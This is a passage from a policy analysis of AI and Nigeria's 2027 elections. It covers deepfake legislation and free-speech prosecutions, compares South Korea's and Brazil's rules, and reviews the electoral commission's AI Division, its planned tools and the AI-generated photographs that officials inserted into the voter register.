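African Liberty's *Safeguarding Nigeria's Elections in the AI Era* (2026) calls for another amendment to the Electoral Act, with compulsory labels on AI campaign material and penalties for content meant to misinform voters. Labels would be a small burden on campaign teams, which are easy to identify, and would cover flattering AI pictures of crowds. A general offence of misinforming voters would apply to many more people, and Nigerians have already seen how the authorities use such offences.

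In 2019 police arrested Agba Jalingo, the publisher of CrossRiverWatch, after he published articles accusing a state governor of corruption. Prosecutors charged him under section 24, and a court later acquitted him, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. *TMT 2025*, a guide to technology law, says that law enforcement has used the section against people who shared false information on social media, and that this has raised concerns about free expression (Osazuwa, Akinmodun and colleagues, 2025).

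Nigeria's Court of Appeal upheld the section in 2019, but the ECOWAS Court found in 2020, and again in 2022, that it violated freedom of expression, and told Nigeria to change it.

The 2024 amendment addresses the objection by requiring a prosecutor to prove that the sender knew a message was false and meant to cause disorder or endanger life. This ought to protect a journalist who makes a mistake. FOLEGAL welcomed the new wording as clear and certain.

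In practice, it has not protected them from being charged. In September 2024, seven months after the amendment, prosecutors charged four journalists under the new section 24 over reports that accused the head of a major bank of fraud, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' case file *Precious Eze Chukwunonso*. The reports do not appear to have been meant to cause a breakdown of law and order. A year later, the State Security Service asked X to take down a post in which the activist Omoyele Sowore called President Tinubu a criminal. When Sowore refused to delete it, the government charged him under the same section. The campaign group SERAP went back to the ECOWAS Court in January 2025 to seek the section's repeal.

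These cases are a strong argument against a new offence of spreading false information, but a weaker one against a narrow law on deepfakes. Such a law could cover only people who try to deceive voters by fabricating a realistic recording of a real person, or by sharing one they know is fabricated. It could exempt satire and anything clearly labelled. It would not have covered Jalingo, the four journalists or Sowore, because their cases concerned things they wrote, not forged recordings.

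Even a narrow deepfake law could harm people who are falsely accused. Senator Oshiomhole's office called a video of him AI-generated when it was probably real, and under such a law he could have asked the police to arrest the woman who posted it. Tinubu's adviser publicly threatened VeryDarkMan with legal action over a doctored video he had not made. Arrest, legal bills and months on bail often punish critics of the government even when they win in court.

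The law's procedures and penalties therefore matter as much as its definition of a deepfake. A safer version would let the person depicted ask a judge to order removal, require some evidence that the recording is fake, and give the police no power to arrest people for sharing it. This would deter people from making deepfakes less than the threat of prison would, but it would address the delay, which existing law handles worst, and give the government fewer ways to punish its critics.

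### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea has one of the strictest election deepfake laws. Since January 2024 it has banned realistic AI-generated video, images and audio for campaigning in the 90 days before an election, even if they are labelled. Offenders face up to seven years in prison. Deepfakes continued to appear despite the ban. The election commission took action against 388 items before the parliamentary election of April 2024, and more than 10,000 before the presidential election of June 2025. The increase could reflect more fakes, better detection or both.

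The Korean law would be risky in Nigeria. It treats a candidate's harmless cartoon-like avatar much like a forged confession if both look real enough, and it depends on the public trusting the election commission to police speech fairly. Many Nigerians do not trust INEC to do that, and SBM says INEC monitors very little content in local languages.

Brazil is a more useful comparison because its rules make platforms remove false content quickly. Its electoral court both runs elections and judges disputes about them. Under a rule from October 2022, platforms have two hours to remove content that the court has ruled false, or one hour starting two days before the vote. If they miss the deadline, they pay a fine for every hour of delay. In 2024 the court also banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI material.

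A case from São Paulo's 2024 mayoral election closely resembles the Nigerian example, although it involved a forged document rather than AI. On the Friday night before Sunday's vote, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a fake medical report suggesting that his rival Guilherme Boulos had used cocaine. By Saturday, judges had ordered platforms to remove it and suspended Marçal's Instagram account. Boulos reached the runoff, and Marçal finished third, about one percentage point behind him. Nobody can say how much the court's order affected the result, because journalists also exposed the forgery within hours. The judges' work was also much easier because Marçal had posted the report under his own name.

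Critics of Brazil's system say that it gives a few judges too much power over political speech, and an order issued in an hour leaves little time to hear the other side. Nigeria could not copy it directly, because INEC is not a court and has no power to judge whether speech is lawful. Two smaller steps are possible before January. The Federal High Court could keep a few judges on call during the final week to hear urgent requests about faked recordings, and INEC could agree with TikTok, Meta and X on where to send the judges' orders. Neither step would require a new Act, but the judges would still need someone to tell them within hours whether a recording was fake.

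## The electoral commission's preparations and the AI photographs in the voter register

INEC could be the body that tells judges, platforms and voters within hours that a recording is fake, at least when the recording is about the election itself. It has had an AI Division since May 2025 and plans to use software to track false claims online, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have started using it. Its most serious known problem with AI-generated images came from its own staff.

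### What INEC has built and what it has planned

In Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, gives the fullest description of INEC's AI work. The account relies mainly on interviews with INEC's AI experts and on internal documents, so it largely reflects how the commission sees itself. Its most recent sources date from March 2026.

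The AI Division belongs to INEC's information and communication technology department. It advises the whole commission on AI, coordinates spending and drafts proposals for new tools, which the full commission must approve. INEC's AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2027 lists four pilot projects.

AskINEC, a chatbot, is the only one of the planned tools that voters would use directly. It would base its answers on passages from INEC-approved documents, which makes invented answers less likely. INEC plans to launch it in English and add Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin later. The INEC Disinformation Detection Platform would scan social media and news sites, flag suspicious items and alert fact-checkers and election observers. INEC also plans a tool to predict the staff and materials each polling unit needs, and a search system for its own employees.

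| Project | Latest status found |
|---|---|
| AI Division | In place since May 2025 |
| AI policy | INEC was still finalising it on 11 November 2026 |
| Software that finds duplicate registrations | In use |
| AI checks on polling-unit results | In use according to International IDEA, but the chairman spoke in October of what AI "could" do |
| Disinformation Detection Platform | In development in spring 2026 |
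| AskINEC chatbot | Demonstration version online in spring 2026 |
| Tool for allocating staff and materials | Under consideration in spring 2026; INEC said in October that it had tested some logistics systems in recent elections |
| Search system for INEC staff | In development in spring 2026 |

There seems to have been no public announcement since the spring that either AskINEC or the detection platform has launched. The platform is the closest thing INEC has to the monitoring SBM wants. Even when finished, it would miss most of what circulates on WhatsApp, because it could scan only public content. International IDEA also does not mention languages when it lists the planned features, and SBM's main complaint about INEC's monitoring is that it covers almost only English.

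### The unit INEC keeps announcing

INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, announced an AI unit several times this autumn. On 14 October he told a forum in Abuja that INEC had set one up in its ICT department, and allAfrica and other outlets later reported a similar development as new. On 2 November he again described a dedicated unit, this time for fighting disinformation, according to The Nigerian Observer's *INEC Sets Up AI Unit, Deploys ChatGPT to Tackle Election Disinformation* (2026). On 25 November his press secretary told a summit on his behalf that INEC had set up an AI division to tackle misinformation and manipulated content.

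This is almost certainly the division that INEC created in May 2025, since it has the same or nearly the same name and belongs to the same department, but its stated purpose has changed. International IDEA describes it as an advisory body that helps the commission adopt AI, while INEC now presents it as a defence against other people's use of AI. These are different jobs, since choosing a good logistics tool takes months of planning, but answering a fake announcement on election night requires staff on duty who can reach the chairman and the platforms immediately.

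INEC does not seem to have disclosed how many people work in the unit or how many fakes it has examined. On 25 November it said it was strengthening its capacity to detect deepfakes, synthetic voices and fabricated videos, but did not claim that it could already detect them reliably.

The Nigerian Observer also reported that INEC had begun using ChatGPT to counter disinformation. A chatbot could help staff translate a Hausa post or draft a correction in several languages. It would be unreliable at detecting whether a voice note is genuine, and INEC would still need people to find such recordings in the first place.

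### Two accounts of the AI Division

SBM wrote in July that the AI Division had launched no major programme. International IDEA's account sounds much more favourable, but it mostly covers different things. It describes two uses of AI already running and four planned pilots.

INEC was using AI to find duplicate registrations well before the division existed. Its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) compares faces and fingerprints across the register. According to International IDEA, the system processed about 12.3 million new registrations after the 2021 and 2022 registration drive and identified more than 2.78 million, over a fifth, as invalid. This was a major use of AI, but the division did not launch it. The four pilots were still plans, and a demonstration version of a chatbot does not amount to a major programme. SBM was therefore probably right about the division, though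 its remark understates how much INEC as a whole relies on AI.

It is less clear whether INEC already uses AI to check election results. According to International IDEA, it uses AI to check that the figure submitted to its online results portal matches the polling unit's official sheet before anyone adds it to other results. But according to allAfrica's paraphrase of his speech on 14 October, Amupitan said that algorithms could identify arithmetical errors, unusual patterns and poor images in uploaded results. He may have been describing a system already in use or one that INEC would like to have. INEC could settle the question by publishing how many result sheets the software stopped during August's governorship election in Osun.

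Such a check would be useful after the portal's failure in 2023. It could catch an official typing 510 when the sheet shows 150, but not a false number that someone forced polling officials to write on the sheet itself. It also comes too early to catch changes at the collation centres, where INEC's own audit found the worst failures of 2023.

The software could also create new suspicions. If it rejects a sheet from a candidate's stronghold, that candidate's supporters will want to know why. INEC plans to publish the outcomes of independent tests of its AI systems but keep some technical details secret so attackers cannot exploit them. This is sensible for security, but many Nigerians may not accept a test result from a commission they distrust. At the October forum, Yiaga Africa warned against using opaque AI platforms for election results.

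### How the photographs came to light

From 9 to 15 October 2026, INEC displayed its preliminary voter register across the country so that people could find mistakes and object to doubtful entries. On 26 October it published the same register online. Screenshots of strange-looking photographs soon spread on social media, many of them linked to Edo State in the south. allAfrica reports that the suspicious images were from Etsako West, a local government area in the state.

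INEC responded the next day in a statement quoted in *INEC launches investigation into voter register AI-generated photographs* (Ugwu, 2026). The commission said it had already flagged some questionable records during the October display and begun to review them. It said the online version was the original preliminary register and did not include all the corrections under way. It also opened an investigation into possible "technical or procedural lapses".

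The register also drew complaints unrelated to AI. Some people who had registered could not find their names, and others alleged that several records shared one National Identification Number, as Ukanwa reported in *INEC Probes Alleged AI Photos, Duplicate Voter Records In Register* (2026). There were also reports of dead people on the register. A missing name could prevent a real person from voting.

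In a television interview on 30 October, INEC's director of ICT, Lawrence Bayode, said that some of the commission's registration officers in various states had used their login details to enter irregular records. Some of the photographs were AI-generated and others resulted from "very bad registration", according to Agbo (2026), in *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register*.

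Two days later Bayode said that ABIS had flagged 268 records for suspected AI-generated photographs or other irregularities, and that staff were reviewing all of them, as Innocent reported in *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (2026). The number of AI-generated photographs among them may therefore be much lower than 268. The whole register could also contain more than 268, because the count leaves out any that ABIS missed.

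On 11 November Mohammed Kudu Haruna, the INEC commissioner responsible for voter education, said the commission had the names of officials in about ten states and that they would face disciplinary action. allAfrica reported that INEC had taken the photographs down. It isn't clear whether INEC also deleted the records they belonged to, how many officials it had identified or whether any have since been punished. INEC is due to certify the final register on 15 December.

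### How an invented face could pass the checks

INEC has not fully explained how the pictures entered the register, but its officials' statements suggest that registration officers could have added them. Officers have access to the system so they can add voters, and no software checks a record until ABIS does so after it is created. An officer with a valid login can therefore create a false record.

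ABIS is mainly designed to catch people who register twice. A face invented by an AI model belongs to nobody, so it should not match any other face on the register. According to International IDEA, ABIS also compares records only with INEC's own data, to reduce false matches. It would therefore not detect a registrant's photograph that looked nothing like the one held by the national identity agency.

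Fingerprints should be harder to fake than photographs, because an officer who used their own fingers for several false voters would create obvious duplicates. But INEC has a special registration procedure for disabled people who are missing some or all of their fingers, and Bayode said that some people had allegedly used official credentials to abuse it. An officer who claimed that a voter had no fingers would need only a photograph, and AI can generate a new one in seconds.

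ABIS did eventually flag the records. Bayode did not explain what triggered the flag. It may have been the quality of the images or an unusual number of special registrations from the same officer.

It is also hard to decide which photographs to remove, because many phones automatically use AI to smooth skin or sharpen a face. Bayode said INEC would not exclude voters whose photographs had been improved in this way, and would remove only pictures that AI had generated entirely. Staff can try to contact each person when there are 268 records, which is a much better test than looking for odd details in a picture. If there were hundreds of thousands, they would have to depend on software, and its mistakes would remove real voters.

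### Motive and effect

Bayode said that INEC knew what the officers had done and how, but added, "honestly, I don't know why." A careless officer might have generated a face because a real voter's photograph was missing or unusable, or a corrupt one might have been inventing voters for a politician. INEC needs to find out which records belong to real voters, because deleting those would punish the voters for an officer's mistake.

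The 2027 vote has not taken place, so none of the records can have affected it. They would also be hard to use on election day, because machines at polling units check a voter's fingerprint or face against the register, and no voter's face would match an AI-generated photograph of a nonexistent person. Someone could still get around this check with help from a polling official.

INEC expects to manage more than 100 million registered voters, so the 268 records are fewer than three in every million. Together they would not have overturned even the 482-vote margin in Osun in 2018, and they seem to be spread over several states. INEC's 2022 review found about 10,000 times as many invalid entries, which did not depend on AI-generated faces.

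The harm to trust is probably greater than the harm to the vote count. A fact-checker can expose a fake result sheet, but a screenshot of a false voter on INEC's website is genuine evidence of a failure. People who see it cannot tell from it whether there are 268 such records or two million.

### A problem SBM did not describe

The register episode differs from the pattern SBM describes, in which an outsider makes a fake, social media spreads it to voters, and the state is too slow to stop it. People who worked for the state introduced the images into the register, and social media users helped to expose them. Better moderation by TikTok or more careful checking by voters would not have kept any of the false photographs off the register.

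The useful remedies are ordinary controls on staff. INEC could require a second officer to approve every special registration and check for officers who register an improbable number of people without fingers. It could also compare photographs with those held by the national identity agency before adding a record, but this would produce more false matches and involve handling more personal data.

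Insiders are easier to trace than whoever made the Tinubu voice notes. INEC said it had identified the officials 16 days after it put the register online, presumably because each had used a personal login.

The episode supports SBM's broader claim that AI has made fakery easy, but it also suggests that the firm looked for the danger in too few places. An election depends on many official records, and someone with access to one of them may only need to get a fake past a computer.

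### The September warning

In a speech in early September, weeks before the photographs appeared, Amupitan called AI-driven disinformation one of the most serious threats to the credibility of the 2027 election. Sani Adams, a fellow commissioner, read the speech to communication scholars on his behalf. According to Premium Times' *AI-driven disinformation major threat to 2027 general election* (2026), manipulated audio and video had become cheap to make and hard to detect, and could reach millions of people before anyone had verified them.

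Arise News' *2027 Polls* sets out the five-point approach in Amupitan's speech. He wanted INEC to plan its technology and public communication together, and to have a team that could answer a falsehood within the same news cycle. INEC would also tell the public about known weaknesses in advance, work more closely with fact-checkers, scholars and platforms, and invest in media literacy. He said the commission would respond to disinformation with better and faster information and would not restrict legitimate journalism or dissent. That was a welcome promise, given how the police have used the Cybercrimes Act.

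The register soon tested two of these ideas. INEC responded to the screenshots within about a day, which is reasonably fast, though it only had to explain its own document, not investigate a stranger's recording. It did much worse at warning people in advance. INEC says it found questionable records during the display in mid-October, but it seems to have said nothing publicly about them until people complained. A short notice beside the online register, with the number of suspect records and a deadline for resolving them, would have made the screenshots much less alarming.

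Amupitan also said in September that INEC was auditing its election technology and considering a mock presidential election to test voter identification and results transmission under realistic conditions. The six-day stress test that INEC reported on 2 December may have come from this idea. A good test of the results portal could build more trust than any AI detector.

He warned again on 2 December that AI tools could clone voices, fabricate videos and produce synthetic documents in seconds (Suleiman, 2026, *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts*). He said people routinely used them, together with coordinated posting, to confuse others about how to vote. But he had told a summit in November that AI "is not an enemy of democracy" and could help with registration and logistics.

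### The unfinished policy

INEC began public work on its AI rules at a workshop in Lagos on 16 March 2026. Ololajulo (2026) wrote in an opinion article, *2027 Polls and AI-mediated Threats*, that the workshop was about a framework to guide INEC's own adoption of new technology. SBM, however, treated it as a first step towards regulating AI in elections. Ololajulo also asked how INEC would answer viral falsehoods in real time, and suggested that it hold another workshop if it had no plan for this.

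In October Amupitan said that INEC was finalising the framework with help from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, a US-based organisation that advises election authorities. The framework's principles include transparency, human intervention and public auditing. On 11 November, eight months after the workshop and nine and a half weeks before the vote, Haruna said the policy was still unfinished but that INEC would share it with the media "very soon".

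Haruna's excuse was that even the most advanced countries lack concrete AI policies because the field is changing so quickly. This is wrong about campaign material, for which South Korea and Brazil both have specific rules. The excuse is more understandable for an election authority's internal use of AI, which few countries have regulated in detail.

The delay may matter less for deepfakes than it appears to, because a policy on how INEC buys and supervises its own software would not require a party to label an AI-generated crowd or specify what TikTok must remove. INEC could issue a campaign rule separately under its existing powers. The policy would be more useful for the results checks, because it could require a person to review every sheet the software rejects and let outsiders audit those decisions. International IDEA also describes a proposed ethics committee with members from civil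 society, which could hear early complaints about INEC's AI systems.

### SBM's recommendations by early December

SBM wanted regulators and technology companies to agree on how to identify and handle AI-generated political content before campaigning intensified. By early December, they had only partly done so. The companies' pledges of help and TikTok's Election Centre came in October and November, well after campaigning had begun. Microsoft and TikTok were also partners in the October forum. These contacts are useful, but there seems to be no published procedure for whom INEC should call about a fake, what evidence it must provide and how quickly each company will respond.

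SBM also asked fact-checkers to expand across the regions and use AI detection routinely. Dubawa was already running suspicious recordings through detectors before the report came out, so the second recommendation was partly in place. It is unclear whether fact-checkers have expanded. INEC said on 25 November that it was working more closely with them, which could speed up their checks on claims about voting procedures but would not give them more staff.

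SBM called more broadly for action that was "organised, resourced, time-bound". INEC has created a division, a roadmap and a five-point approach, so organisation on paper is no longer its main gap. It was still short of money in mid-November, and it has not given a firm public date for finishing the AI policy or launching the detection platform. SBM called the March workshop "a start, not a system". That is still a fair description of INEC's work against AI fakes, though not of its long-established use of AI on the register.

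INEC is unlikely to build and test a reliable monitoring platform in the six weeks before the presidential vote. It could still set up a small team for the final days, with speakers of Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin and direct telephone contacts at the platforms, broadcasters and fact-checking groups. The team could quickly answer false claims about the date of the vote, the location of polling units or the chairman's statements, because INEC already knows the facts and doesn't need an AI detector to check them. It could not judge every suspicious recording of a politician.
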